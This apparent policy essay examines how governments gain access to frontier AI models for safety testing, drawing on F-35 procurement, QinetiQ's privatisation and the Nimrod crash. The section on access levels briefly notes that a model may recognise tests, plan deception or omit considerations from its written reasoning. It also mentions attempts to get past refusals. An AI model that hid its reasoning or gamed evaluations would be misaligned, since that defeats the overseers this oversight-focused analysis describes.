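A sole buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, when it was fashionable to make one contractor responsible for a weapon throughout its life. The Pentagon therefore did not buy much of the technical data it would later need to maintain the aircraft without the company.

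Under the Pentagon's standard terms, the government's rights in technical data depend largely on who paid for the development. If the government paid for all of it, it can use the data as it likes. If both sides paid, it can generally use the data for government purposes, which include giving it to a competing repair firm. If the company paid, the government can do little with detailed design data outside its own offices. A right to data is also of little use until the government orders the company to deliver it, and ordering it years later can be very expensive.

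In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the American F-35 fleet could fly its missions only about 55% of the time, far below the services' goals. Slow repairs were one reason, and military repair depots lacked some of the technical data they needed. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the original arrangement had created a "perpetual monopoly" and that he would not repeat it with the next fighter.

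The evaluators had trouble too. Some threats are too dangerous or too scarce to reproduce on a test range, so the test office needed a simulator in which pilots could fly the F-35 against them. In 2015 the programme gave up on Lockheed's simulator and asked the Navy to build one, but the Navy's version still needed Lockheed's software model of the aircraft. Pilots did not finish the required simulated missions until September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024, more than four years late. Dependence on Lockheed explains only part of the delay, because the simulator was also difficult to build for other reasons.

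The Pentagon was the main customer in the largest weapons programme in history and still failed to secure the data it needed. AISI began with a promise of "early or priority access", a phrase nobody had defined. If a buyer as strong as the Pentagon can forget to ask for the data it needs, a weaker one has to be even more specific about which version of a model it will get, for how long, and with what information.

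### Why an AI developer can refuse

Governments are minor customers for frontier models, so they have little influence as buyers. In 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. OpenAI's revenue that year was about $13 billion, so even the full amount, spent within a year, would have been about 1.5% of it. A British department buying chatbot subscriptions has even less influence. Developers have also usually finished training a model before the testers ask to see it, so they don't need the state's money to complete it.

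A model is also easier to steal than a missile, because anyone who copies its weights has the model, while an evaluator who dismantles a missile learns a lot about it but can't then build more. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, has said the AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. This weakens the companies' claim that the weights are safe only with them. But each copy would give thieves another target, so it doesn't follow that the companies should send the weights to a dozen institutes.

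Most access depends on voluntary agreements, and the companies decide how much to offer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. All three vary widely. Evaluation periods before release range from no time to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. By AISI's estimates, a week is barely enough to run its lightest automatic tests and have staff check the results.

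### From the public interface to the company's staff

The shallowest form of access is an ordinary customer account, which lets an evaluator observe how the product behaves and test whether prompts can get past its refusals. But Charnock and colleagues note that the product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that usage limits may prevent the evaluator from running enough tests for reliable statistics. If the evaluator has to wait for the public release, the findings also come too late to influence that release. Early access through the same kind of interface fixes the timing but not the other two problems.

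The next level of access is a version of the model without safeguards, which developers often call "helpful-only". When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether it could. The version without safeguards will attempt an answer, which biologists can then judge. AISI can also compare the two versions to work out how much protection the safeguards add. This level is essential for testing dangerous abilities, because a criminal may eventually get round the safeguards or steal the model.

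Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide some or all of it from customers. This reasoning can show whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because it decided not to try. It may also include a remark that a situation looks like a test, or a plan to deceive someone. The absence of such passages is weaker evidence, since a model can act on a consideration that it leaves out of its written reasoning.

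Evaluators with access to a model's internals can measure things that they could otherwise only estimate by sampling its answers. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer in 1% of attempts, an evaluator who tries 100 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99 to the power of 100 is 0.366). With log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer without having to see it. Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while working, for signs that it recognises a test.

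Full access to the internals, which Charnock and colleagues call "white-box", would let the evaluator train the model further. A few days of extra training can sometimes bring out an ability that prompting did not, and someone who stole the weights could do the same training. Companies have good reasons to be careful, since even log-probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and design. Controlled interfaces could let evaluators run many of these tests without holding the weights, though some of the tools for doing this privately are still slow and awkward with large models.

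Training records can show whether the test questions appeared in the training data, in which case a high score may only reflect memorisation. They can also show what behaviour the developer rewarded and whether earlier versions produced worrying results. An evaluator who sees only the finished model has to guess at all of this.

Finally, evaluators can talk to the people who built the model, who know which tests they quietly dropped and which results surprised them. Assessors embedded in the company get the most from this, but interviews can also help visiting evaluators, as the non-profit METR found when it assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and could see its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee who tracked AI's contribution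 to the company's research. METR relied mainly on this information and ran only a few tests itself.

METR had deep access by the standards of the field, but it relied on Anthropic to report Anthropic's own scores correctly. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. A defence laboratory would let a manufacturer correct factual errors, but would be uneasy about letting it edit the conclusions.

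AISI and CAISSI seem to have good access to unprotected models but rather poor access to anything further inside. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had given both institutes versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. OpenAI gave AISI details of unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of the programs that monitor its models. The American institute, then called CAISI, found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one working day. Voluntary access worked as intended here, because OpenAI got free help with a serious fault and its customers became safer.

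| Access to closed models | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Use before release | Often, by agreement | Often, by agreement |
| Version without safeguards | Yes, from Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes, at least from Anthropic |
| Written reasoning | Yes, for some models | Not publicly known |
| Internals | No public example; companies refused to hand over weights in 2023 | No public example |
| Training records | Disputed: AISI claims some insight into development, while its researchers reportedly get no training details | Not publicly known |
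| Company staff | Regular contact with safety teams | Regular contact with safety teams |

A public institute can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, because anyone can download them. In 2025, CAISI tested several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running the weights on its own computers. An institute can therefore examine a Chinese open model much more closely than an American closed one, although it still gets no training records.

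### How AISI lost and regained access in autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, had extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cyber security, while Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, had looser safeguards. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), published on 9 September, reported that Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and did not submit it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute before a release. AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, which is the shallowest form of access.

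OpenAI behaved differently in the same week, allowing AISI to test its Astra model, which it released on 3 September and rated "critical" for cyber abilities. The Cabinet Office told reporters that AISI continued to work closely with industry, including Anthropic. But *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described fears of a growing protectionist trend among American developers, after the temporary export restrictions on two earlier Anthropic models in June.

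On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this account to Bloomberg the next day. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to these releases and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

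A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make American systems secure before partners received the models, and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". The policy makes some sense, because a model that finds security flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government would want to repair its own networks before anyone else can search them. But it suits AISI poorly, because AISI belongs to a close ally and the faults it finds in a model's safeguards would also threaten Americans.

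It is unclear how far the request explains Anthropic's conduct. Butcher wrote that a White House order had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but the press reported the restriction two weeks before it reported the request. If the policy covered every new frontier model, officials may have raised it with Anthropic privately in August, but then it is odd that OpenAI gave Astra to AISI at the beginning of September. Perhaps the companies received different requests, or interpreted the same one differently. Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, according to a Politico report relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Both companies declined to comment.

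On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The often-quoted figure of 17 days runs from Politico's report to the Telegraph's, so it measures how long the dispute was in the news, but AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, nearly six weeks before the Telegraph's report. As The Straits Times described it, the reversal allowed developers to share models with AISI but did not require them to. OpenAI, at least, resumed sharing, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November before its release.

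AISI regained the access it had treated as routine, but a minister had to secure it by persuasion because no British law, contract or court could have helped him.

### The American framework that the public cannot read

The request to withhold models from AISI came while the United States was setting up its own early access. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to prepare a classified testing process and a voluntary framework for developers. The classified process measures models' cyber abilities and sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted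 partners receive it, and choose those partners together with the government.

The order's 30-day access period was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is also a maximum, so under the order's wording a company that handed over its model two days before giving it to partners would still be taking part. A defence contract would normally state the minimum access that testers must get.

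The framework is also narrow because the order defines covered models by their cyber abilities. It does not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The order gives CAISI no role by name. The lead departments consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but the secretary has no other role.

The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) added that officials had not said when companies would begin using it.

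Representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House on 4 August to go through the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that officials would give the details only to the companies attending, and that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was uncertain how final the framework was. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that, according to people familiar with the framework, it exempted open-weight models. The exemption makes some practical sense, since officials can download these models themselves and the best of them lag behind the closed ones. But officials can download them only after release, when nobody can recall them.

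Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what criteria it would use. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined, in a letter, to produce key documents despite the agreement.

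The government has good reason to classify the benchmarks, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn what officials fear. It is much harder to justify hiding the unclassified terms, such as how long the government keeps a model and who may see the results. Companies that were not in the room on 4 August need those terms to know what to expect. British officials needed them too, because the terms might have shown whether the September request was part of the framework or a separate decision.

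It is also doubtful that participation is voluntary. In late June, according to 高, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually. Constantin (2026), citing CNBC's reporting, writes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the government was also approving the lists of organisations that could use the most capable cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the result a "soft compliance system", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

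The American state can therefore get access without being a large customer, because companies know it can restrict exports. This power is similar in strength to a defence ministry's power over its contractors, but a contractor can read its contract and take the ministry to court over it, while an AI developer under the framework has to guess what officials will do if it declines. That uncertainty probably makes the developer more cooperative with the White House and less willing to cooperate with anyone the White House distrusts.

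### What the law can compel in Europe and Britain

The European Union has the clearest legal right to examine a frontier model. Under Article 91 of its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate serious risks at European level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

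The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can require access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer to learn about its tests and safeguards. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, 3% would be about $390 million, considerably more than OpenAI's Pentagon contract was worth.

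The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, and there seems to be no public example yet of an evaluation under Article 92. So far, Article 92 is useful mainly as a threat, which may be enough to get a company to answer an informal request. The Act is less suited to testing before release, because its duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market. A company that objects to a request can also delay releasing its newest model in Europe.

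More routine access comes through the EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, time and information, which under the code may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues tried to define these terms concretely. They matched best practice to conversation with the model and minimal information, the state of the art to limited access to the model's internals and substantial information, and the most innovative standard to full access. If they are right, a company could follow best practice while telling its evaluators very little. They suggest this lowest level of access for minor updates and low-risk models, which would be sensible if the code made the same distinction.

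Britain has no comparable power. In late 2024 Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said the government would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law, but no bill followed. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and, as Jones described it, require the government to monitor and restrict possible precursors. Monitoring might in practice require access to models, but the bill is mainly about a ban, and bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support.

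Narayan's plans in October were more modest. According to Butcher, he intended to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make operators of critical infrastructure report more AI-related security breaches. The government would learn sooner when an AI attack had hit a power company, but the amendment would not let AISI examine the model the attackers used.

### Would compulsion produce better access?

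One argument for relying on goodwill is that companies may volunteer information the state doesn't know to ask for. A law can make a company hand over a model and answer written questions, but it cannot easily make an engineer mention that one result looked strange. When OpenAI showed AISI unfinished safeguards, it expected to benefit from the criticism. A company that expected a fine would have been more likely to respond through a lawyer. Early access also takes up the time of company staff, who have to set up secure accounts and explain the system. Charnock and colleagues list this and the risk of leaks as the two main drawbacks of deeper access, but think companies could reduce both with methods that other industries already use.

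Access that depends on a company's goodwill is least reliable when a test matters most. A company confident in its model loses little by sharing it, but one that is behind schedule, worried about its model or under pressure from its own government has reasons to skip the test. Outsiders also cannot tell how often AISI has given way to stay on good terms with companies, because the public rarely learns what it asked for and did not get.

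British defence has tried both voluntary and compulsory disclosure of suppliers' accounts. From 1968 officials relied on an agreement with industry. By 2011 a government review led by the economist David Currie had concluded that the agreement was out of date and left the ministry short of information, and Parliament made disclosure compulsory in 2014. Suppliers kept working with Dstl and did not tell their engineers to say as little as possible, but they had a strong reason to cooperate because they wanted the next submarine contract. An AI company with little British government business would have less to lose by being uncooperative.

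Some developers might object less than ministers expect. 高 reported that Anthropic favours mandatory testing and would let the government block a dangerous release, while OpenAI wants a single federal standard set by Congress and Google prefers an independent body that industry supports and the government oversees. Anthropic's position fits awkwardly with its treatment of AISI in September, though a company can consistently ask for compulsory testing at home while yielding to its own government about testing abroad. Compulsory testing would also remove a cautious company's worry about losing weeks to a rival that releases without waiting.

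A British law would probably not have given AISI access in September. Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in Britain and a conflicting request from the White House, which had already used export controls against it that summer. It would most likely have complied with the request and delayed the model's release in Britain. It would have been more useful for the two governments to agree on a fixed period after which American officials would no longer object to AISI's tests.

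Domestic law could still set a minimum for any model that a company sells in Britain. Parliament could require the company to give AISI a version without safeguards, including the model's written reasoning, along with the company's own test results and at least 20 working days for testing. That is the upper end of what evaluators now get, and it would give AISI enough time to complete its standard tests and, in many cases, start a more serious investigation. Access to model internals and interviews could remain voluntary at first, because they depend more on trust and carry a greater risk of leaks. AISI should also publish a list of the access it requested and what each company provided. Companies would then find it harder to refuse without the public noticing, and Parliament would know whether it needed to require more access.

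## What happened when Britain sold most of its defence laboratories?

A government gains little from access to a weapon or an AI model if it has nobody to judge what it finds. In 2001 Britain moved about three-quarters of the people who did this work for its Ministry of Defence into a new company, QinetiQ, which it later sold, and kept the rest as Dstl. QinetiQ remained the ministry's main source of independent advice. In 2004 it approved safety work on an RAF aircraft without reading the reports, and two years later the aircraft caught fire in the air.

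### Dividing the scientists

Before the split, all these people worked for the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA), which the ministry formed in 1995 from an earlier research agency and about a dozen technical offices. DERA did research, advised on purchases and ran the test ranges. The ministry cut its research budget by over 40% in real terms between 1992 and 1998, and DERA was struggling to maintain its range of expertise.

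In 1997 DERA's managers set out five options. They recommended either transferring the work to university-run laboratories or bringing in private investors, and said that only private investment would raise much money for the government. They did not mention that it might also make them rich. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report* (2008), by the MPs who examine government spending, criticised the ministry for accepting the advice without an independent check. The ministry saw no reason to have checked a policy decision. That is a weak answer, because the managers were advising on the future of their own laboratories, and such advice should be treated with as much suspicion as a manufacturer's advice about its own missile.

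The ministry and DERA's managers first wanted to sell nearly everything. The Pentagon objected because American laboratories shared sensitive research with DERA and did not want a private company to have it. Hansard (2000) names several senior Pentagon officials who wrote to London about the plan. The ministry dropped the plan in 1999 and chose one that kept about a quarter of the staff in government.

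Officials and DERA's experts went through the agency's divisions, teams and individual staff to decide who would stay in government, as a minister explained in Hansard (2002). Dstl got the most sensitive work, such as chemical and biological research, along with most of the records from international projects. The test ranges went to QinetiQ, although the ministry needed them to buy weapons sensibly. The ranges required expensive modernisation, and the sale was partly meant to attract private capital. The ministry had decided what to keep mainly by asking what was too secret to sell, and paid less attention to what it would need to check its suppliers' work.

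Parliament's objections had less effect than the Pentagon's, because the Pentagon could stop sharing research and the Commons Defence Committee could only publish reports. The committee published four on the plan. In June 2000, according to Public Finance's *MPs slam revised plans for defence research sell-off* (2000), it said that the risks far outweighed the benefits and that nobody had tested the assumption that private ownership would be cheaper. The government went ahead the next month.

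British arms companies worried that DERA, which held their designs, was about to become a competitor, as Ramo-Wooldridge had been to the American aircraft firms. They had often given it designs without keeping proper records, because they thought of it as part of the ministry. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) describes how the ministry sorted 148,000 records, most of them in about eight months. QinetiQ could keep a company's information only if it supported continuing work for the ministry. The companies received lists of what had gone where, but the descriptions were often too vague to be useful.

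An AI developer that shares details of its safeguards with a public institute faces a similar risk, since a later government could close, merge or sell the institute. The access agreement should specify what would then happen to the developer's information.

### Firewalls inside QinetiQ

QinetiQ could now advise the ministry on a purchase and also help a company bid for the contract. The ministry therefore required QinetiQ to report every potential conflict of interest and propose a "firewall", which usually meant separate teams, computers and files. If a firewall would not be enough and QinetiQ was the only source of independent advice, the ministry could make it withdraw from the bid. The ministry also kept a special share, which let it veto deals that would give an unsuitable outsider control over QinetiQ.

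By June 2006 QinetiQ had reported more than 310 potential conflicts. The ministry required firewalls in 43% of cases and saw no conflict in 36%. In the other 21%, QinetiQ gave up the work. Nobody independently checked that the firewalls worked, apart from a committee of QinetiQ's own board, which a ministry official attended as an observer. The ministry did not decide to audit them until September 2006, five years after the split.

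### £107 million for ten managers

The ministry wanted an investor to develop QinetiQ before selling shares to the public. It started looking in March 2002, when markets were poor, and ended up with one credible bidder, the American private equity firm Carlyle. Carlyle's bid valued the business at £374 million. After being named preferred bidder, Carlyle negotiated that valuation down by £55 million, partly because of a deficit in the pension fund.

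Most of the reduction, £30 million, came from a supposed fall in the value of QinetiQ's contract to run the test ranges, which the two sides were still negotiating. The Public Accounts Committee pointed out that Carlyle's calculation left out the fees for individual tests, which the ministry expected to bring in £50–60 million a year. The National Audit Office thought the reduction was not properly justified. The ministry and its bankers disagreed, and said a delay might have lost them the only serious buyer.

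Carlyle and QinetiQ's staff bought 37.5% of the company in February 2003, and the deal brought the taxpayer £155 million, including repaid loans. When QinetiQ joined the stock market three years later, its shares were worth £1.3 billion. The National Audit Office worked out what each group of investors had gained by then:

| Investor | Paid in 2003 | Value in February 2006 | Value for each £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
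| Top ten managers | £0.54 million | £107.45 million | £200 |
| Wider group of 245 managers | £0.45 million | £65.26 million | £145 |
| Other staff who bought shares | £4.63 million | £41.04 million | £9 |
| Ministry of Defence | £78.12 million | £689.92 million | £9 |
| Carlyle | £42.25 million | £374.22 million | £9 |

The managers did so much better because of how Carlyle designed the scheme. Carlyle and the ministry held most of their investment in safer shares that paid a fixed 9% a year. The managers held only ordinary shares, which received most of the growth in value. They also received extra shares if the value of the ministry's and Carlyle's investment more than tripled, and the top ten managers received more if it quadrupled. The ministry had modelled growth of up to five times, which would have given the chief executive, Sir John Chisholm, about £10 million, but his shares were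 worth £26 million at the flotation.

QinetiQ's managers would have lost their money if the company had barely grown, and most ordinary staff chose not to take that risk. Chisholm says he had warned the ministry that a private equity deal might make managers very rich. But the managers helped to shape the scheme while Carlyle was still competing for the company, and the ministry took no specialist advice on it.

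The ministry called the privatisation excellent value. By October 2007 the privatisation had raised £576 million after costs, and the ministry still owned shares worth £235 million. The ministry argued that the managers had earned their rewards by increasing the value of the taxpayer's shares, and that QinetiQ now offered a secure future for 13,500 jobs and important defence skills. The Public Accounts Committee reported an estimate that taxpayers could have received £90 million more if the ministry had sold Carlyle slightly less of the company and given managers and staff smaller rewards. The estimate assumed that QinetiQ would still have grown just as fast, which the ministry doubted and nobody can test.

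A high share price is also weak evidence that Britain was getting better advice. QinetiQ's British revenue rose by only 3% between 2003 and 2006, and most of its growth came from buying American companies. The government had sold QinetiQ partly to improve its work, but the National Audit Office could not tell whether the ministry was getting cheaper research or better service, because the ministry had not fully developed ways to measure either.

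### The 25-year contract for the test ranges

On the day the Carlyle deal closed, the ministry and QinetiQ signed the Long Term Partnering Agreement. Under it, the ministry pays QinetiQ up to £5.6 billion to run the ranges and other test facilities for 25 years.

The contract was meant to fix a problem with how DERA charged for the ranges. Each customer had paid a portion of the fixed costs, which made a single trial extremely expensive, so project teams avoided the ranges and DERA had too little money to maintain them. Under the new contract the ministry pays the fixed costs centrally, and each project pays only the direct cost of its own trial. This is a sensible way to fund an evaluator, because project managers will be tempted to test less if it saves them a lot of money. The contract also assumed £136 million of investment and rationalisation in its first five years.

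The ministry and QinetiQ renegotiate the price every five years. The National Audit Office warned that the ministry might then have to accept large increases, because it had no other supplier and no good measure of what the tests should cost. From the tenth year, QinetiQ could also end the contract if it disliked the result of a review. The auditors told the ministry to build cost benchmarks from QinetiQ's past performance and from foreign ranges before the first review in March 2008. In June 2008, the Public Accounts Committee was still asking for robust benchmarks.

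The ministry still depends on QinetiQ, and in 2025 it extended the agreement to 2033 for about £1.5 billion. In published evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2026, a QinetiQ director called the company a 25-year partner of the ministry and said it believed passionately in such arrangements. He may be right that a range needs a long contract, because nobody will invest in a radar they may lose in two years. An AI institute has no such reason for a long commitment, since its cyber ranges can become too easy for AI models within months. It could buy the ranges on short contracts and keep the designs and data.

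### The safety case for the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, serial number XV230, finished refuelling in the air over southern Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds the crew had warnings of fire and smoke. They turned towards Kandahar airfield and followed their emergency drills, but the fire was in a part of the fuselage they could not reach. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, and all 14 people on board died.

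The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and touched a pipe carrying very hot air. The danger had built up over twenty years. The original manufacturer installed one hot pipe in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, added another in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989.

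The ministry had a good chance to find the fault between 2001 and 2005, when the Nimrod got its first safety case, the documented argument that it was safe to fly. BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, did the first two phases, the ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work cost over £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

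BAE knew the aircraft best, but it was also judging its predecessors' designs. Nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The review's executive summary, which a training company republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened next.

BAE rushed the work. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague suggestion that somebody should do more. One of these, Hazard H73 (the risk of fire from the hot pipes), was in both groups, so the percentages overlap.

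At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE deliberately did not tell them how many hazards it had left open. This misled QinetiQ, but a competent adviser could have discovered the truth by reading BAE's reports.

QinetiQ had never settled what its role was. It sent a poorly briefed employee to the most important meeting and asked no searching questions. It also failed to check whether BAE had put each risk in a suitable category and supplied evidence that the precautions would work. It then supported the sign-off without reading any of BAE's reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reported that QinetiQ's task manager either signed off the reports himself or approved the decision to do so.

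The project team, which was BAE's customer, had given the job to a fairly junior person with too little supervision. The team's own plan required an independent safety adviser to audit the case, but it had not properly appointed one. It also did not read BAE's reports carefully. The team and its adviser both approved the work without checking it.

The team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open. It rated H73 "Tolerable", on grounds that Haddon-Cave called manifestly inadequate. In November 2004, months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the burst should have served as a warning.

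### Haddon-Cave's recommendations and the firms' replies

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all of them. He wanted the safety of military aircraft to be regulated by an authority independent of the people who operate them, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to do this. The authority is part of the ministry, so it is independent of the squadrons and project teams but not of the defence secretary.

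He also wanted the ministry to bring safety cases back in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", because the word "safety" makes it easy to assume from the start that a system is safe. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. He recommended changing the relationship between the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ, and asked for a culture in which people question assumptions, including those of their superiors.

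BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is literally true, since most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it. But British and American air accident investigators supported the RAF inquiry's main conclusions, and BAE had left the hazard open, whether or not that hazard caused this fire. News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* records that Haddon-Cave called BAE "a company in denial". QinetiQ said it needed time to digest the report and would try to learn from everything in it. The defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the ministry's mistakes.

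### How much was privatisation to blame?

Privatisation probably played a fairly small part. Haddon-Cave assigned BAE and the project team "substantial responsibility" for the failed safety case and QinetiQ only "a share". He criticised ten people by name. Three worked for BAE and two for QinetiQ. The other five were on the ministry's side, three in the project team and two senior officers who had run the logistics organisation above it.

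The review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, describes years of pressure on that organisation. From 2000 it had to cut its costs by 20% within about five years, while reorganising repeatedly and supporting wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, ended full airworthiness audits and removed a senior officer from the chain responsible for airworthiness. The Nimrod team's leader said he felt "abandoned". An RAF review had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources and growing demands could threaten the Nimrod's safety, but officials dismissed parts of it as crew-room gossip.

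The ministry was also late in replacing the Nimrod. Without those delays, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006. Campaigners argue in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* that the airworthiness failures began before the 1998 cuts. They have a point about the aircraft, which flew with all three design flaws for more than a decade while the state still owned all its laboratories.

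It is also hard to blame private investors alone, because the ministry still owned about 58% of QinetiQ when the company supported the sign-off in 2004. DERA had charged its customers for work too, so the incentive to please a project team existed before the sale. The firewalls would not have helped, because they dealt with conflicts of interest and QinetiQ's main failure was not reading the material.

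The sale may still have made things worse. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ "fundamentally lax and compliant", and a company that wants more work from a project team has a reason to be compliant. QinetiQ's senior managers also stood to gain from rapid growth, though the review's summary does not connect their shares with the Nimrod. The sale also left the ministry with fewer scientists of its own who could recognise a poor adviser. But anyone at the ministry who read the report could have seen that 40% of the hazards were open, even without training in aeronautical engineering.

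The ministry had also decided to have BAE write most of the safety case, which it could equally have done while it owned DERA. This kind of outsourcing probably did more harm than the sale, because the project team acted as though it had handed over responsibility along with the work.

### When to trust an independent adviser

An AI company can also hire an outside evaluator, or a government can hire one to help its own institute. The Nimrod case suggests asking who pays the evaluator, what it reads, whether it can refuse to sign off, and who checks its work.

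QinetiQ failed as a safety adviser even though the ministry was paying it. The project team wanted to finish the safety case, and a difficult adviser would have made that harder. A safety adviser should report to someone who has no deadline to meet, and should receive the same fee if it refuses approval. Similarly, the official responsible for putting an AI model into government offices should not also choose and pay the person who judges whether it is safe. This is a risk in Britain because AISI moved in July 2026 from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which also promotes the use of AI across the public sector.

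The adviser must have access to the evidence and use it. QinetiQ could have read BAE's reports but relied on what it heard at meetings. METR also relied mainly on Anthropic's own information when it assessed Mythos 5.1, but it was open about this, so readers can give its conclusion less weight. Every adviser should list what it read, which tests it ran and which results it took on trust.

Checking a sample would often be enough to expose work as poor as BAE's. If 40% of the hazards on a list were open, a checker who picked ten at random would have had about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of picking no open ones. An AI institute could check a developer's safety case the same way, by choosing a few tests to rerun. This would catch widespread carelessness but would be much less likely to find a single fatal mistake, so the most dangerous hazards need a full check every time.

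An adviser also needs a way to refuse to sign a safety case. Advisers seldom get proof that a system is dangerous, but they often find too little evidence to judge, and that has to be an acceptable reason to refuse. The refusal should go to someone above the project as well as to the project's manager, who could otherwise look for a more agreeable adviser. AISI does not certify models, so it doesn't have to sign bad safety cases. But if it has had too little time to test a model, it should say so publicly before the release.

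Finally, the state needs its own staff who can tell whether the adviser has done the work. In a speech to the oil and gas industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave warned organisations that outsource work not to "outsource your thinking". AISI is better placed than the Nimrod team was, because its staff run tests themselves and would probably notice if a contractor had not done its tests. CAISSI, with its much smaller budget, would find such failures harder to notice if it had to rely on contractors for much of its testing.

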